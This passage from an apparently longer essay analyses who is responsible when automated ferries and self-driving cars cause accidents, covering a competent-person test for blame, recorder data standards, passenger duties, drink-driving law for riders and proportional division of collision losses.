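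US aviation regulations similarly make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation, and courts have consistently upheld this. Elish objects that responsibility has stayed with the pilot even though control has since spread to designers and software.

The argument that punishment prevents accidents holds only where the master has the power to prevent them. The threat of punishment may persuade a remote master to refuse a departure in fog, if she can do so without losing her job, but it can't make her repair a camera that she doesn't know is faulty. Punishing her anyway may make the next accident more likely. Calvert and colleagues attribute aviation's safety record partly to systematic reporting of all incidents, and people report less when an honest account could send them to prison.

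The case of the tanker *Hebei Spirit* shows how strictly a court can judge a ship's officers. The tanker was anchored off South Korea in December 2007 when a crane barge that had broken loose from its tow drifted into it, causing a large oil spill. A year later, an appeal court jailed the tanker's master and chief officer, holding that they should have done more to avoid the collision and limit the spill. The supreme court overturned the prison sentences in 2009 but let fines for pollution stand.

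Strict answerability is easier to defend if it does not automatically lead to punishment. It is fair to require anyone who accepts command to explain an accident, even if they did nothing wrong, because explaining is a small burden and may prevent another accident. Compensation need not depend on proof of fault either, but it should come from the company or its insurer, which can afford it and spread the cost. Salter expects that insurers might then try to recover the money from those who wrote the algorithms. Suspending a licence protects the public and requires evidence that the person is unfit to hold it. Punishment condemns a person, so it requires that they had the fair chance Hart described.

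### The competent-person test

Investigators can decide whether someone had that chance by asking whether a competent person with the same control, information and time would probably have prevented the harm. If not, the person does not deserve blame for failing to prevent it. If so, they may deserve blame, unless they have an excuse such as sudden illness.

Unlike the five conditions of control, which show in advance who is in a position to act, this test looks back at one event. Its terms need some care:

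- A competent person is trained and takes ordinary care under the same working conditions. The standard is not the best operator on her best day.
- The information includes whatever ordinary care would have revealed. Otherwise, people could escape blame by not looking. It excludes what anyone learned only after the accident.
- The time runs from when a competent person would have noticed the danger, not from when the machine raised an alert.
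- Preventing the harm means avoiding it without causing something as bad, such as drifting into a moored boat.

In Tempe, a competent operator would probably have looked up and braked, so Vasquez was open to blame. If she had been looking down to log a fault on the tablet, as Uber required, a competent operator might have been doing the same, and responsibility would have shifted to the managers who had operators both watch the road and log faults. If she had waited for the car's alert, she would have had a fifth of a second, too little time for anyone to react. In Las Vegas, the controller was in storage, so even a competent attendant could not have done much better.

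Lapses of attention are the hardest to judge. If most trained people stop watching closely after half an hour, it is unrealistic to define a competent operator as one whose attention never lapses. An operator whose mind wanders despite her efforts may therefore count as competent, and the company has to answer for relying on constant vigilance. Choosing to stream a television show is different, because a competent operator could have left it off.

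#### One operator, one ferry or three

Staffing alone can change the result of the test. The grey kayak appears 45 metres ahead, and the ferry needs 21 metres to stop under reverse thrust. The operator therefore has 24 metres, or 8 seconds, in which to notice the kayak and press stop. Suppose that a competent operator succeeds nine times in ten if she is watching the right screen, and that with only one ferry she is watching it 90% of the time. Her chance of preventing the collision is:

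0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

If she divides the same attention equally among three ferries, she watches each for only 30% of the time:

0.3 × 0.9 = 27%

With these invented percentages, an equally careful operator would probably prevent the collision in the first case and probably fail to in the second. If the kayak appears while she is properly attending to another ferry, she does not deserve blame, but the company that gave her three ferries to watch may.

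A dividing line at 50% is crude, since a chance of 49% hardly differs from one of 51%. The estimates will rarely be precise enough for that difference to matter, and a court should want a much clearer result than 51% before it punishes anyone. Simulator trials could supply better estimates if other qualified operators faced the same screens and workload without knowing when the kayak would appear.

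### When the person with the button fails the test

If a competent person could not have prevented the harm, investigators should find out what was missing and who decided to leave it out. They can then apply the same test to that decision.

| What was missing | Who made the decision | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A usable control, such as the controller in storage | The operating company | Would a competent manager have kept it within reach? |
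| Information, such as a sign that the software had missed a kayak | The designer of the display | Would a competent designer have foreseen the need and shown it? |
| Time, because the operator was watching three ferries | Whoever set the staffing | Would a competent manager have hired a second operator? |
| An outside check on the whole arrangement | The authority that approved it | Would a competent inspector have found the weakness? |

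Designers, managers and inspectors should also be answerable only if they had a fair chance to prevent the harm. They usually did, because they had weeks or months to decide, while the operator had seconds. Lacking information they should have gathered, such as how often two ferries need help at once, doesn't excuse them. If nobody had a fair chance, there is a real responsibility gap, but the company should still pay for the damage.

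More than one person can also pass this test. Vasquez could have prevented the death in Tempe, and so could Uber's managers. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, monitored operators' attention as they drove and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Although later improvements can make earlier decisions look more careless than they were, Uber didn't need hindsight to think of a second operator, because it had employed one until a few months before the crash.

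Public authorities can share responsibility too. The NTSB found that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests of self-driving cars, and listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. An authority that approves the example ferry with one operator for three boats should likewise have to explain why it thought this would work.

Companies may try to settle the matter in advance by having attendants sign a statement accepting responsibility for stopping the vessel. A signature can show that an attendant accepted the role, but he may still be unable to see the water, reach a controller or stop the vessel in time.

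## How can it be shown afterwards who could have acted?

After an accident, a company can produce an attendant's signed statement within minutes, but it is much harder to establish what he could see and reach at the time unless equipment recorded it. The competent-person test depends on these facts, so without a record a stop control does little to keep anyone answerable. If an operator failed to respond to a kayak and said her screen was blank, nobody could prove whether that was true.

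Da Luz treats evidence as one dimension of human control. After an incident, investigators must be able to work out what happened and whether someone could realistically have intervened. In Tempe, they could check Vasquez's claim that she had been using the car's tablet, but only because the tablet kept its own data.

### What ships record

Under section 9.10 of Part II of IMO's MASS Code, ships should log their performance, failures and incidents. The main provisions are:

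- The company should keep the data for a set period of at least 30 days.
- The data should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operation and automated decisions.
- The flag state's administration and marine investigators should get the data on request.
- Data stored on board should survive an incident and be retrievable afterwards.

Remote operations centres should also keep their data in tamper-proof storage.

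The Code doesn't list what a "complete record" contains. For an automated decision, a builder might log only that the ferry held its course. To find out why it didn't avoid a kayak, engineers would also need the camera images, the objects the software detected and the software version, so they could rerun the decision. Thirty days is also a short time to keep the record. If a kayaker reports a near miss after six weeks, the company might already have deleted the evidence.

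The Code also applies the existing rules on voyage data recorders, the ship's black box. IMO's *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012) sets out what they store. For the rudder, engines and thrusters, the recorder logs each order, the response, and which control station was in use. It can replay the radar and electronic chart as they appeared on the bridge, and it identifies each alarm separately. One copy of the data is kept in a capsule built to survive fire and lying on the seabed, another floats free if the ship sinks, and a third stays inside the ship.

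The standard assumes a crewed bridge. If the ship loses all power, the recorder only has to keep recording sound from the bridge, for two hours. On an uncrewed ferry, this would capture sound from an empty space but not the boat's drift or the passengers' button presses. The ferry's recorder needs enough battery power to keep logging those too.

A voluntary British code, Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2023), adapts the list to remote control. It suggests that both the vessel and the control centre keep records. For each steering or thrust command, the records should show the signal sent, the signal received, the equipment's response and the report returned to the control centre. The code also calls for images of what operators saw, a general view of the control room, and a log of which centre had control and when it changed. The industry has since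 issued a newer version, the Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024).

### What cars record about who was driving

After a crash in an automated car, the driver and the manufacturer may dispute whether the driver or the software was at fault. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, therefore requires a recorder for automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The recorder logs when the system switches on and off, when it signals the driver to take over, and whether the driver ended automated driving by steering, braking or accelerating.

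The United Nations vehicle forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). These vehicles need a recorder, and UN News (2026) reports that its data must be available for oversight. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, such recorders must timestamp each activation, deactivation, departure from the approved operating conditions and fallback response, and must store data continuously around a collision. During the drafting, the working group on recorders agreed to require camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

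A ferry's log should show who was driving separately for steering and speed, since an operator can override one without the other.

### What an adequate record contains

To judge whether the ferry's operator could have prevented a collision, investigators need eight kinds of information.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Control mode | Whether the software or a person controlled the steering, and who or what controlled the speed |
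| Authority | Which named person could stop the ferry without asking anyone |
| Screens | Whether the kayak was visible, and which ferry the operator had in front of her |
| Alerts | What the system had told her, and when |
| Button presses | Who tried to intervene, from the control room or the cabin |
| Link delay | How old her picture was, and how long her commands took |
| Command receipt | When the ferry received each command, if it did |
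| Actual motion | What the ferry then did |

Together, the recorder standard and the British code cover much of this, but neither lists the name of the person with authority or the stop controls that passengers can press. The record also has to include the operator's other two ferries, since one of them may have been the reason she looked away.

### A stop that arrives too late

Suppose the grey kayak again comes out from behind the barge, 45 metres ahead, and this time the operator is watching the right screen. The mobile network is congested, so pictures from the ferry reach her 1 second late, and her commands take 6 seconds to arrive. The ferry then takes its usual 2 seconds to respond before slowing at 0.3 metres per second squared. The times are invented.

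| Time | What happens | Where it would be recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32:00 | The kayak appears, and the software does not detect it | Ferry's cameras and detection log |
| 14:32:01 | The kayak appears on the operator's screen | Screen recording |
| 14:32:05 | She presses stop, 30 m from the kayak, though her screen still shows 33 m | Control-room log and screen recording |
| 14:32:11 | The command reaches the ferry, 12 m from the kayak | Ferry's command log |
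| 14:32:13 | Reverse thrust begins, 6 m from the kayak | Thruster log |
| 14:32:15 | The ferry hits the kayak at 2.3 m/s | Speed and impact sensors |

The operator pressed the button in time, but the command was delayed and reached the ferry too late. If it had arrived at once, the ferry would have stopped after 21 metres, 9 metres short of the kayak.

A log of presses alone would not show this. It would show only a press at 14:32:05 and a collision 10 seconds later. Because a ferry that is slowing down takes longer to reach the kayak, an investigator would be wrong to compare those 10 seconds with the ferry's 12-second stopping time and conclude that the operator pressed 2 seconds too late. The ferry's own log would also be misleading, because the stop command first appears there at 14:32:11, as if the operator had watched the kayak for 10 seconds before reacting.

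Investigators can see the 6-second delay only by comparing the two logs, and only if the clocks agree. If the ferry's clock were 6 seconds slow, both logs would show the stop at 14:32:05 and the delay would not be visible. Under the standard for ships' recorders, the time comes from an outside source, which avoids this problem.

The 7-second window for car images would also be too short here. It would start at 14:32:08, after the operator had pressed the button, and miss the moment when the kayak appeared. A ferry needs to keep at least several minutes of records, because the link may have been slow for some time before the emergency.

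The conclusion could change depending on what the operator's screen showed about the link. If it had warned her of long delays for five minutes, a competent operator would probably have stopped the ferry before the kayak appeared. If it showed a normal connection, she had no reason to stop, and investigators should ask who decided how bad the link had to be before the ferry entered its fallback state automatically. If a manager had set the limit at a 10-second delay, that setting allowed the ferry to travel at full speed when no remote stop could arrive in time.

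That manager made the decision weeks earlier, so it would not appear in any log of the crossing. The company should therefore keep dated records of its safety settings, software updates and staffing decisions, with the name of the person who approved each one.

### Who holds the data

IMO's *Guidelines on Voyage Data Recorder (VDR) Ownership and Recovery* state that the shipowner always owns the recorder and its information. The owner must also make sure that someone preserves the data after an accident, because IMO considers an investigator unlikely to arrive soon enough to do so. According to a notice from the Isle of Man Ship Registry (2023), the investigator then takes custody of the data, so the company whose conduct is in question holds the evidence first.

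A dispute over a Tesla crash shows how that can go wrong, even without proof of dishonesty. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

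Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of data about what its systems had detected and planned. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. When Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued, Tesla said it had never received the complete snapshot. In 2024 their lawyers obtained the car's computers from the police. A hacker working for the lawyers recovered the snapshot and found confirmation that Tesla had received it within moments of the crash.

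*Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that the data had been on Tesla's servers all along. Tesla said it had searched its indexes under the usual identifiers and found nothing. The plaintiffs accused it of hiding and trying to destroy evidence. The judge found negligence but not enough evidence of intent, and ordered Tesla to pay the costs of recovering and testing the data. A jury later found Tesla partly liable in the case.

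The recovered data did not settle who could have prevented the crash. A video made from it showed the car detecting a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) ahead. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee, and both could be right. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) notes that the car recognised it was leaving the drivable area but never alerted him. At 62 mph, the car would have covered the 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds, so an alert when it detected the pedestrian would probably have come too late. A driver watching the road could have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road much sooner.

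A ferry company could avoid much of this dispute by automatically sending a sealed copy of the data to the maritime authority after every impact, override or emergency stop. Anyone injured should be able to get the same data the company has, with software to replay it. Maritime UK already suggests that investigators receive such software free. Where several companies are involved, as on the ferry Estelle, their contracts should also require the software supplier and the network provider to preserve their parts of the record.

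### Why investigators separate learning from blame

Safety investigators look for causes so they can prevent future accidents. IMO's casualty investigation code states that these investigations do not seek to apportion blame or determine liability, which are matters for the police and the courts.

Keeping safety investigations separate from court cases makes it easier for people to give honest accounts. In the timeline, only the operator may be able to explain that she ignored the link warning because it appeared every day. If she kept quiet for fear of prosecution, operators of other ferries might go on ignoring the same warning. US law similarly bars people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's report on the accident as evidence.

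The uses of recorder data are hard to separate. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Voyage Data Recorder (VDR/S-VDR) and Casualty Investigations* (2024) describes recorders as mandatory equipment to help investigators identify causes. But Steamship Mutual, a liability insurer, tells shipowners that the same data is extremely important for protecting their interests after an accident.

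Courts should be able to use the machine data, because injured people might otherwise have no way to prove their case, and fear of prosecution does not affect what a thruster log records. Recordings of conversations in the control room need stronger protection because they are closer to witness statements. Operators may stop discussing their doubts aloud if they expect a prosecutor to hear the recordings.

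### How much to record in the cabin

The British list includes pictures from the control room but not footage of passengers. Cabin footage could still be useful evidence, because it might show that a passenger reached for the stop control but couldn't lift the cover, which a log of presses wouldn't record. But on thousands of crossings where nothing went wrong, it would also show who travelled together, who was ill and who was drunk.

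European data protection law allows companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it only as long as necessary. The ferry can log which button someone pressed without identifying the person. Its cabin camera could overwrite its footage every hour. If someone presses a control, calls the operator or falls overboard, or if the ferry hits something, the system would save the footage from the minutes before and after for investigators. It could record sound only while the call line is open, because passengers' conversations rarely help explain a collision.

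The operator's screen recording complicates this because it also copies any cabin picture she has open. The company could save that picture separately and delete it on the shorter schedule, so that the main recording shows only that it was open. Investigators would still know where she was looking, without the company keeping a month of passenger footage.

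## What do passengers who do not steer owe?

Cabin footage might show that a passenger looked at the emergency stop as the ferry closed in on a kayak but did not press it. Whether that was wrong depends on what the passenger knew and had agreed to do. People aboard a self-steering vessel differ widely in both.

### Four people with different choices

A ticket holder pays for a seat on a service that someone else runs. A hirer rents a self-steering boat for an afternoon and chooses where it goes. An owner sits in the cockpit of a private boat while it steers itself. A fourth person has a safety task, such as watching the water or helping others into lifejackets. This person may be a paid attendant or a traveller who agreed to help, like someone seated beside an airliner's emergency exit. Hanlon (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, argues that cars need a similar "designated duty passenger".

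| Person | Knows | Chooses | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket holder | What the notices and announcements explain | Whether to board | The ferry, with the wall controls |
| Hirer | What the rental company explained, and who is in the party | Destination, departure time and guests, within the company's limits | The boat, and the whole trip by cancelling or turning back |
| Owner aboard | The boat's condition, its manual and its past faults | Equipment, maintenance, route and whether to go | The boat, any function with an override, and the trip |
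| Person with a safety task | What the training covered | Whether to accept the task | Whatever the control that comes with the task can stop |

People often use "passenger" for all four, but only the ticket holder clearly has no duty to operate the vessel. The roles can change during a trip. If the remote operator asks a ticket holder over the loudspeaker to watch for a swimmer, and he agrees, he has taken on a safety task for the next few minutes.

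Ticket holders may know even less than the table suggests. According to *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a study of driverless taxis, vehicles run by Pony.ai had an SOS button above the front passenger seat, where it was easy to overlook. The researchers found nothing in the vehicle that explained it. One participant said that riders enter a phone number, tap to start and set off, without any explanation of what to do in an emergency. A ferry company that explained as little would have weak grounds to blame passengers for not using the controls.

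### What a ticket holder owes

Passengers should follow safety instructions, leave the equipment alone and not misuse the controls. On a 12-metre ferry, this includes sitting down when asked to over the loudspeaker, not covering a camera with a coat, and not pressing the stop button for fun. These duties are easy to justify because they take almost no effort and require no judgement about the vessel.

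Drinking complicates passengers' duties a little. The U.S. Coast Guard's *BUI Initiatives*, its advice on boating under the influence, warns that drunk passengers are more likely to be injured or fall overboard. On an uncrewed ferry, their fellow passengers would have to rescue them. Someone who takes the ferry home instead of driving has still made a good choice, so it would be harsh to tell drunk people to stay away. They owe the others some care, such as staying in their seat, and the company should decide when someone is too drunk to travel without an attendant.

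Passengers should also report danger that anyone would recognise, such as smoke in the cabin or a person in the water. They don't have to understand the ferry to press the call button and describe what they see. But they have no duty to keep watch, because they never agreed to, so they may sleep through the crossing.

A duty to press stop is harder to defend. It should apply only when the passenger has noticed a plain danger, knows what the control does and can press it without putting anyone at risk, and when nobody better placed is already acting. Suppose the ferry is about to leave the quay while a swimmer clings to the hull, and a passenger standing at a clearly labelled stop button sees this and does nothing. Most people would condemn the passenger, just as they would condemn someone on the quay who ignored a button there.

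The comparison with the quay shows that people have this duty because they can easily help, not because they bought a ticket. Legal systems differ on whether to enforce it. German criminal law punishes people who fail to help in an accident when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them, while English law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger.

### Why failing to press is harder to blame

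To blame someone for misusing the stop button, an investigator has to show that they pressed it on purpose and had no honest reason. Blaming someone for not pressing it is much harder, because the investigator has to show that an untrained passenger recognised the danger and knew that pressing would help in the time available, which was only 8 seconds in the case of the grey kayak.

A good safety record gives passengers an excuse for not pressing the stop button. Someone who has watched the ferry steer around 20 kayaks reasonably expects it to avoid the next one. With 11 other people in the cabin, each passenger may also assume that someone who knows more would have pressed the button by now. And the company sold them a trip on which they could read or sleep, so it can't fairly say afterwards that they should have kept a lookout.

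Pressing the stop button in error is different from misusing it. If a passenger mistakes a floating log for a swimmer and stops the ferry, she has used the button as its designers intended, and fining her would teach other passengers to hesitate. Someone who presses it for fun, or to trap another passenger on board, deserves blame. If the stop makes another passenger fall and break a wrist, the person who misused the button caused the injury by a deliberate act.

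Doing nothing is not always the lesser wrong. A commuter who knows that a swimmer will be crushed, and doesn't press the stop button because he is late for work, behaves worse than a bored teenager who stops the ferry in open water. Wrongly pressing the button and wrongly leaving it alone differ mostly in what the person knew and what can be proved. A deliberate press usually shows what the person meant to do, while an untouched button may mean indifference, confusion or trust in the software. A company can therefore reasonably ban malicious pressing, but it shouldn't have a rule that punishes passengers for failing to press.

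### Could a panic button make a drunk passenger a driver?

A passenger who deserves no blame could still be in legal trouble if a statute applies to anyone who is able to control a vehicle. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argues in Gazetteer SF's *Robotaxis promise safety, but legal experts warn of liability risks* that a panic button, or a button that ends the ride early, gives a robotaxi rider some control over the car. He says the law may require surprisingly little control to treat someone as the driver. A drunk rider whose robotaxi killed someone might then face a charge such as manslaughter while driving drunk. Leaving the button alone would not help, because in Widen's view "the presence of the feature is what creates the risk".

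In *Human Masters/Robot Servants*, Widen and Wolf (2025) warn that people can be liable without fault merely because they own an automated vehicle or are able to control it. A loss that exceeds their insurance can ruin them. Widen and Wolf want engineers to treat legal outcomes as design requirements, so that a car sold as suitable for taking drunk people home also protects them from prosecution. They also want Congress to protect owners who ride in their own automated cars, much as the federal Graves Amendment protects rental companies from liability for their customers' accidents.

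Designers who followed only the first piece of advice might remove the stop button, which would protect the rider from prosecution but put everyone in front of the vehicle at greater risk. The extent of this conflict depends on the wording of each state's law.

#### California

California's offence covers a person who "drives". The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis, *AB 2502* (2026), explains that driving means intentionally making a vehicle move, even slightly, by exercising actual physical control over it. A court held in 2011 that a front passenger who grabs the steering wheel can count as driving. But the committee says it may be very difficult to show that someone was driving if they sat in the back of a fully autonomous car and never touched a control that moves it.

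On this test, a passenger who has a stop button and doesn't press it should not count as a driver. Pressing "pull over" is less clear, because the car then moves to the kerb on the rider's instruction. Tapping to start the ride comes even closer to causing the car to move. California separately defines the "operator" of a car with an empty driver's seat as whoever causes the autonomous technology to engage, but the drink-driving offence doesn't use the word "operator".

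#### Florida

Florida's law is broader because it also covers people in "actual physical control" of a vehicle. Under the standard jury instruction in Justia's *In Re*, this means a person must be in or on the vehicle and "have the capability to operate" it, whether or not they are operating it. Read literally, this definition could cover a passenger with a control panel.

Courts have read capability more narrowly, to mean practical ability, according to *DUI Actual Physical Control*, a page by a Tampa defence lawyer. Courts look at whether the person had the key or could start the vehicle without it, whether they were in the driver's seat, and whether the vehicle worked. A robotaxi passenger in the back seat has a working vehicle, and a prosecutor might compare the phone app to a key, but a button that can only stop the car doesn't give the passenger the practical ability to drive it.

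Florida's traffic law also treats an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator "unless the context otherwise requires" (Florida Senate, *2023 Florida Statutes*, 2023). A prosecutor could argue that someone can be in actual physical control without being the operator. Florida's courts have had little chance to settle such questions. In *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, Smatko (2026) found no reported decision in the state even on injury claims involving fully autonomous vehicles.

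#### How far the argument goes

Widen's argument is therefore weakest for a passenger who can only ask a robotaxi to stop, and much stronger for an owner who can switch the car to manual driving. The manufacturer's assurances may not help that owner. *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (JURIST, 2023), a commentary by Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, discusses cars whose drivers may read or watch a video until the car signals them to take over. It points out that the manufacturer's intent does not necessarily decide who is criminally liable. *Designated Driver-Less Cars?* (Keeffe, 2023) argues that current law in Georgia supports holding intoxicated drivers of autonomous vehicles liable.

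Waymo told Gazetteer SF that its passengers would not be responsible for injury or damage that its vehicles cause. That is reassuring about compensation, but a company can't decide whom the state prosecutes. Koopman thinks that a drunk rider "should have no culpability at all". He and Widen want lawmakers to place liability explicitly on the companies, unless the passenger behaved recklessly or negligently. The article describes no case in which a court convicted a passenger because of a stop button, so the danger for now is that the law is unclear.

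California nearly removed part of that uncertainty in 2026. The final version of AB 2502 defined driving to include using features that need a person's supervision or may prompt a person to take over. It expressly excluded systems that do neither, which would have protected robotaxi passengers. No legislator voted against it on the floor, but the governor vetoed it on 27 September. In his veto message, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2502* (2026), he objected that undefined terms such as "driver support features" would leave police and courts trying to understand a car's software before they could decide whether someone was driving. Passengers still have to rely on earlier court decisions. Elsewhere, most states have done nothing to prepare and the others have passed inconsistent reforms, as Hubbard and Starger (2025) complain in *The Collision Course Between Outdated State Laws and Automated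 Vehicles*.

### The same trap on the water

Boating law raises a similar problem, but the answer depends more on a person's role than on what they can reach. According to FindLaw's *Operating a vessel*, the US federal rule on boating under the influence differs by type of vessel. On a recreational vessel, a person is operating if they have "an essential role" in its operation while it is under way, such as navigating or controlling the propulsion. On any other vessel, the rule covers crew members, pilots and people standing watch.

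If the example ferry ran in the United States, a drunk passenger would meet neither test, regardless of what buttons were on the wall. An attendant employed as crew would be covered. A passenger who had agreed to keep a lookout might count as standing watch, so a company should not give that task to anyone who has been drinking.

The hirer and the owner are more exposed to liability, since federal law also counts a boat rented for the renter's own pleasure as recreational. Commander Hudspeth, in *I Drank, but I Didn't Drive*, an article for the Coast Guard, explains that someone else can also be operating the boat even when a "designated driver" is at the controls. Handling the throttle or telling the helmsman where to go can be an essential role. A hirer who types in the name of an island is giving much the same instruction, but to software.

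A guest with a stop button is in a less certain position. An emergency stop controls the propulsion, but having one within reach hardly amounts to an "essential role" if the guest does nothing else on board. The regulation doesn't define that phrase, so hearing officers examine the circumstances, including the person's age, experience and familiarity with the area.

An owner who realises she has drunk too much and presses stop has probably made the boat safer, but she may still count as operating it. Under the federal definition, a vessel is under way unless it is anchored, aground or tied to the shore, so a drifting boat is under way. In another Coast Guard article, *Is It BUI? — Negligent Operations? — Or Both?*, Hammond imagines a patrol that finds a 16-foot (5-metre) boat adrift after sunset without lights, with one drunk person on board. The patrol charges that person as the operator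 and also for the missing lights.

Some boating rules use the same words as the road laws that worry Widen. The federal rule for national park waters (eCFR, *What are the regulations regarding operating a vessel while under the influence*) bans "being in actual physical control of a vessel" while impaired. Florida's definition of operating a vessel is broader and includes being in command, or having responsibility for the vessel's navigation or safety while it is under way.

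A Florida case shows how little physical control that definition requires. Pumphrey Law Firm's *Florida Court Issues Major Ruling On What It Means To “Operate” Vessel* describes a man named Burke, who told an officer that he was in command of a boat and pointed out its safety equipment. Judge Brian Miller of Wakulla County refused to dismiss the charge against him, even though Burke was not physically controlling the boat. The ruling has limited weight, because at that stage the judge had to view the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution. But it suggests that in Florida, having a safety task could expose a person to prosecution more than having a stop button would.

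Legislators could remove most of this risk without taking away anyone's stop control. A short provision could state that having or using a control meant for passengers does not by itself make someone a driver, operator or master. The ordinary rules should still apply to people who choose the voyage or accept command.

### What an owner aboard must still do

An owner who doesn't steer still has duties, starting before departure. Chapter V of SOLAS, which unlike most of the treaty also applies to pleasure craft, requires the master to plan the voyage before going to sea. On a self-steering boat, this means comparing the forecast wind, visibility and traffic with the conditions in which the system works. The owner should also check the sensors and battery, install safety updates, and make sure that someone on board can take over.

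The owner's most powerful control is the decision to sail. If he knows that the cameras miss grey kayaks at dusk, leaves at dusk anyway and the boat hits one, he can't defend himself by saying that he wasn't steering, because he could have chosen another time. The manufacturer is responsible for a hidden fault that no careful owner would have found.

The collision regulations require a lookout on private boats under way, as they do on ships, with no exception for an owner who goes below to sleep while the boat steers itself. Some harbours have stricter rules. According to Soyer, Tettenborn and Leloudas in *Remote Controlled and Autonomous Shipping*, a study of British law, a vessel on automatic pilot in the port of Plymouth must have a competent helmsman at a steering position. On the Humber, a power-driven vessel under way needs a competent person on the bridge. Soyer and colleagues recommend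 lifting such rules for autonomous ships that meet set safety standards. Until a port does so, an owner there has to stay at the helm, even if the boat can steer itself.

An owner who wants to drink or sleep can hand command to someone else on board, if that person is competent and agrees before departure. A Florida statute in FindLaw's *Incapacity of operator* prohibits an owner from knowingly letting someone operate a boat if a physical or mental disability makes them incapable of it. The statute was written with people in mind, but an owner who knowingly relies on software in conditions it can't handle is making a similar mistake.

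Britain's planned immunity for users of self-driving cars doesn't extend to boats, so boat owners can't expect the same protection. If something goes wrong, the owner may also have to take over, show the right lights, call for help and assist anyone in the water.

### Does using a self-steering vessel create a debt?

These duties concern what people do on a particular trip. Another dispute is whether someone who has done nothing wrong still owes something for the risk the vessel imposes on others.

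In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin ask whether users of autonomous cars should have a duty to watch the road and intervene. They accept such a duty only if users have a real chance to prevent accidents. Otherwise the law would declare that a person had killed someone through inattention when paying attention would have made no difference, which they compare to defamation. The duty would also make automated cars much less useful to people who cannot drive.

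Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin then consider making users pay for accidents without blaming them. They reject charging only the person whose car crashed, because that person took the same risk as every other user and was merely unlucky. They accept a version in which all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, because users jointly create a risk to other people and each owes a contribution for taking part.

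A passenger aboard the ferry when it hit a kayak did nothing different from one who crossed safely an hour earlier. If either owes something, both do. A small insurance charge in every fare would treat them alike, unlike a bill sent only to the 12 people on the unlucky crossing.

Others hold that riding creates no responsibility at all. Mind Matters' *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), an opinion piece about a Florida law, argues that the user of a fully autonomous car is no more responsible for its software than a taxi passenger is for the driver. It argues that responsibility has moved to manufacturers, and warns that reckless ones could escape blame if the law fails to recognise this, leaving riders and pedestrians to pay for the damage.

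Passengers may pay the same fare under either position. A taxi company also insures its cars and recovers the cost from customers, and nobody concludes that the customers share in the driver's guilt. The positions differ on why passengers pay. For Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, users owe the payment because they help to create the risk. On the taxi view, the payment is part of the price of a service, and any obligation to the kayaker belongs to the company. This difference matters in practice if the company has too little insurance, because only the first view gives a reason to collect more from users as a group.

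The taxi view suits the ticket holder better. She doesn't choose the software, the speed or the number of boats per operator, and she can't find out whether the company has skimped on cameras. Her demand helps keep the service running, just as demand from people who send parcels helps keep lorries running, and those people owe the victims of a lorry accident nothing beyond the price they paid.

The argument from shared risk fits the private owner best. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin wrote about people who use automated cars, many of whom would own them. Like those car users, a boat owner decides how often to expose others to the risk and keeps the benefit. Compulsory insurance for owners of self-steering boats would put Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's proposal into practice. It would cover accidents that no owner could have prevented, while an owner who sailed carelessly would still be held individually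 responsible.

The hirer falls between them. For an ordinary trip within the rental company's limits, the hire price can cover the risk, as a fare does. If the hirer insists on crossing a crowded regatta for the view, he adds a risk that the company and other hirers did not create, so he owes more care and perhaps more money.

A passenger who accepts a safety task owes a duty because he accepted it, whether or not he paid for the trip. Neither argument explains this duty. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's requirement of a real chance to intervene still protects the passenger from blame. A traveller who agreed to watch the port side kept his promise if the kayak came from starboard. If it came from port while he was looking at his phone, he has to explain why he wasn't watching, but he deserves blame for the collision only if watching would have given him time to prevent it.

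## How can a passenger's share of responsibility be kept in proportion?

A passenger may be partly to blame for a collision without deserving to pay for all of the harm. A moment's thoughtlessness can contribute to an injury that costs more than the passenger will earn in ten years, even though the vessel's owner, operator and builder all had more say in its safety. A court can divide the loss in proportion to each party's fault. Alternatively, fares or insurance can spread the cost over everyone who travels, without blaming any of them.

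### Dividing a loss between vessels

Collision law has divided losses by fault for more than a century. The rule comes from a convention that 24 countries negotiated in Brussels in 1910, published in UK Treaty Series' *International Conventions for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1913). Under article 4, if two or more vessels are at fault, each is liable in proportion to its fault. If a court cannot establish each vessel's degree of fault, or the degrees appear equal, the vessels share the loss equally.

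When two vessels are at fault, each owes other people only its own share of any property damage. For death and injury, the vessels are jointly liable, so an injured person can claim the full amount from either one. The vessel that pays can then recover anything above its own share from the other.

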